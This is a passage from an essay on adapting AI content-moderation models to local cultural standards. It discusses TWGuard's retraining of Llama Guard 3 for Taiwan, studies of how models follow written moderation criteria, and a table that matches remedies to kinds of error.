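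In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) did something similar for Taiwan. They point out that places with the same language may have different standards, since requests about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore. They retrained Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety filter, on Taiwanese text and raised its F1 by 0.289 on a scale from 0 to 1. The retrained model's rate of wrongful flags was roughly 0.2%, compared with roughly 3.9% for the strongest rival, a reduction of 94.9%.

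Those results probably overstate how well the method works, because the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts. People reviewed only the texts that American moderation tools had selected, with at least two people labelling each one. About nine in ten of the harmless examples can't have come from this review. If the American tools missed a Taiwanese insult, Chu and colleagues may have trained their model to treat it as safe.

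A national panel may still not reflect the views of minorities within the country. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) proposes modelling how each person's combination of backgrounds affects what they find hateful, and lists sparse data among the main obstacles. Five countries, five religions, two sexes and four age groups make 200 combinations, so recruiting five raters for each would require 1,000 people.

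### Writing local context into the policy

The easiest way to add local knowledge is to write it into the policy, for example by stating that "Paki" is harmless in Pakistan. This should work better than only naming the country, which helped FlanT5-XXL but not GPT-4. But the model has to apply the rule, and models often fail to.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models on the same texts under different written rules. One rule covered harmful intent, and another covered usable instructions for causing harm. Asking how to kill a person and get away with it breaks only the first rule, because the question contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 70B judged that the question broke both.

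When these two rules required different verdicts, GPT-5.2 gave the correct verdict under both for 17% to 53% of texts, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 7% to 47%. The exact figures are uncertain because the correct answers came from another model's scores. However, in a sample of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with at least 82% of those answers for each rule.

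Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to react too strongly to harsh words, even when the rules excuse quoted or joking uses. They did not test rules about countries, but a rule that excuses a local word could fail in the same way. Before relying on such a rule, a platform should run the same posts with the rule, without it and with the opposite rule, and check that the verdicts change when they should.

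### Matching the remedy to the error

| Remedy | Explanation it assumes | Errors it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the country out, or debias tuning | Narrative or artefact | Verdicts that change although the country is irrelevant | Lost context |
| Retrieved background | Context | Missed slang, allusions and local grievances | Collecting and checking the material |
| Local labels | Context | A threshold that differs from local people's | Recruiting raters, and a separate standard for each country |
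| Local rules in the policy | Context | A few known words or situations | Testing whether the model obeys |

*The remedies, by the explanation for a changed verdict that each takes to be true.*

The wrong remedy can make the distortion worse. GPT-4 already agreed with Singaporeans less than with Americans when the prompt named no country, so training it to ignore the country would preserve that difference. Retrieved facts about Saudi law would do little for a model that misreads any prompt with a persona, and might give it more material for a stereotype. Testing for an artefact first takes less work than any of these remedies.

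Researchers may be able to combine retraining with local labels. They could replace L(x_c, y) in Piot and colleagues' loss with L(x_c, y_c), where y_c is the label from the country's own raters, and apply the penalty only when the cue moves the model away from y_c. The model could then clear "Paki" for Pakistan without a penalty, but it would still be penalised for clearing the song remark for Saudi Arabia if Saudi raters called the remark hateful.

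None of these studies tried this. The 1,580 posts with labels from five countries would be enough for a first attempt, because engineers at Meta often needed only a few hundred expert labels to retrain a moderation model. For Saudi Arabia, somebody would first have to collect the labels y_c.
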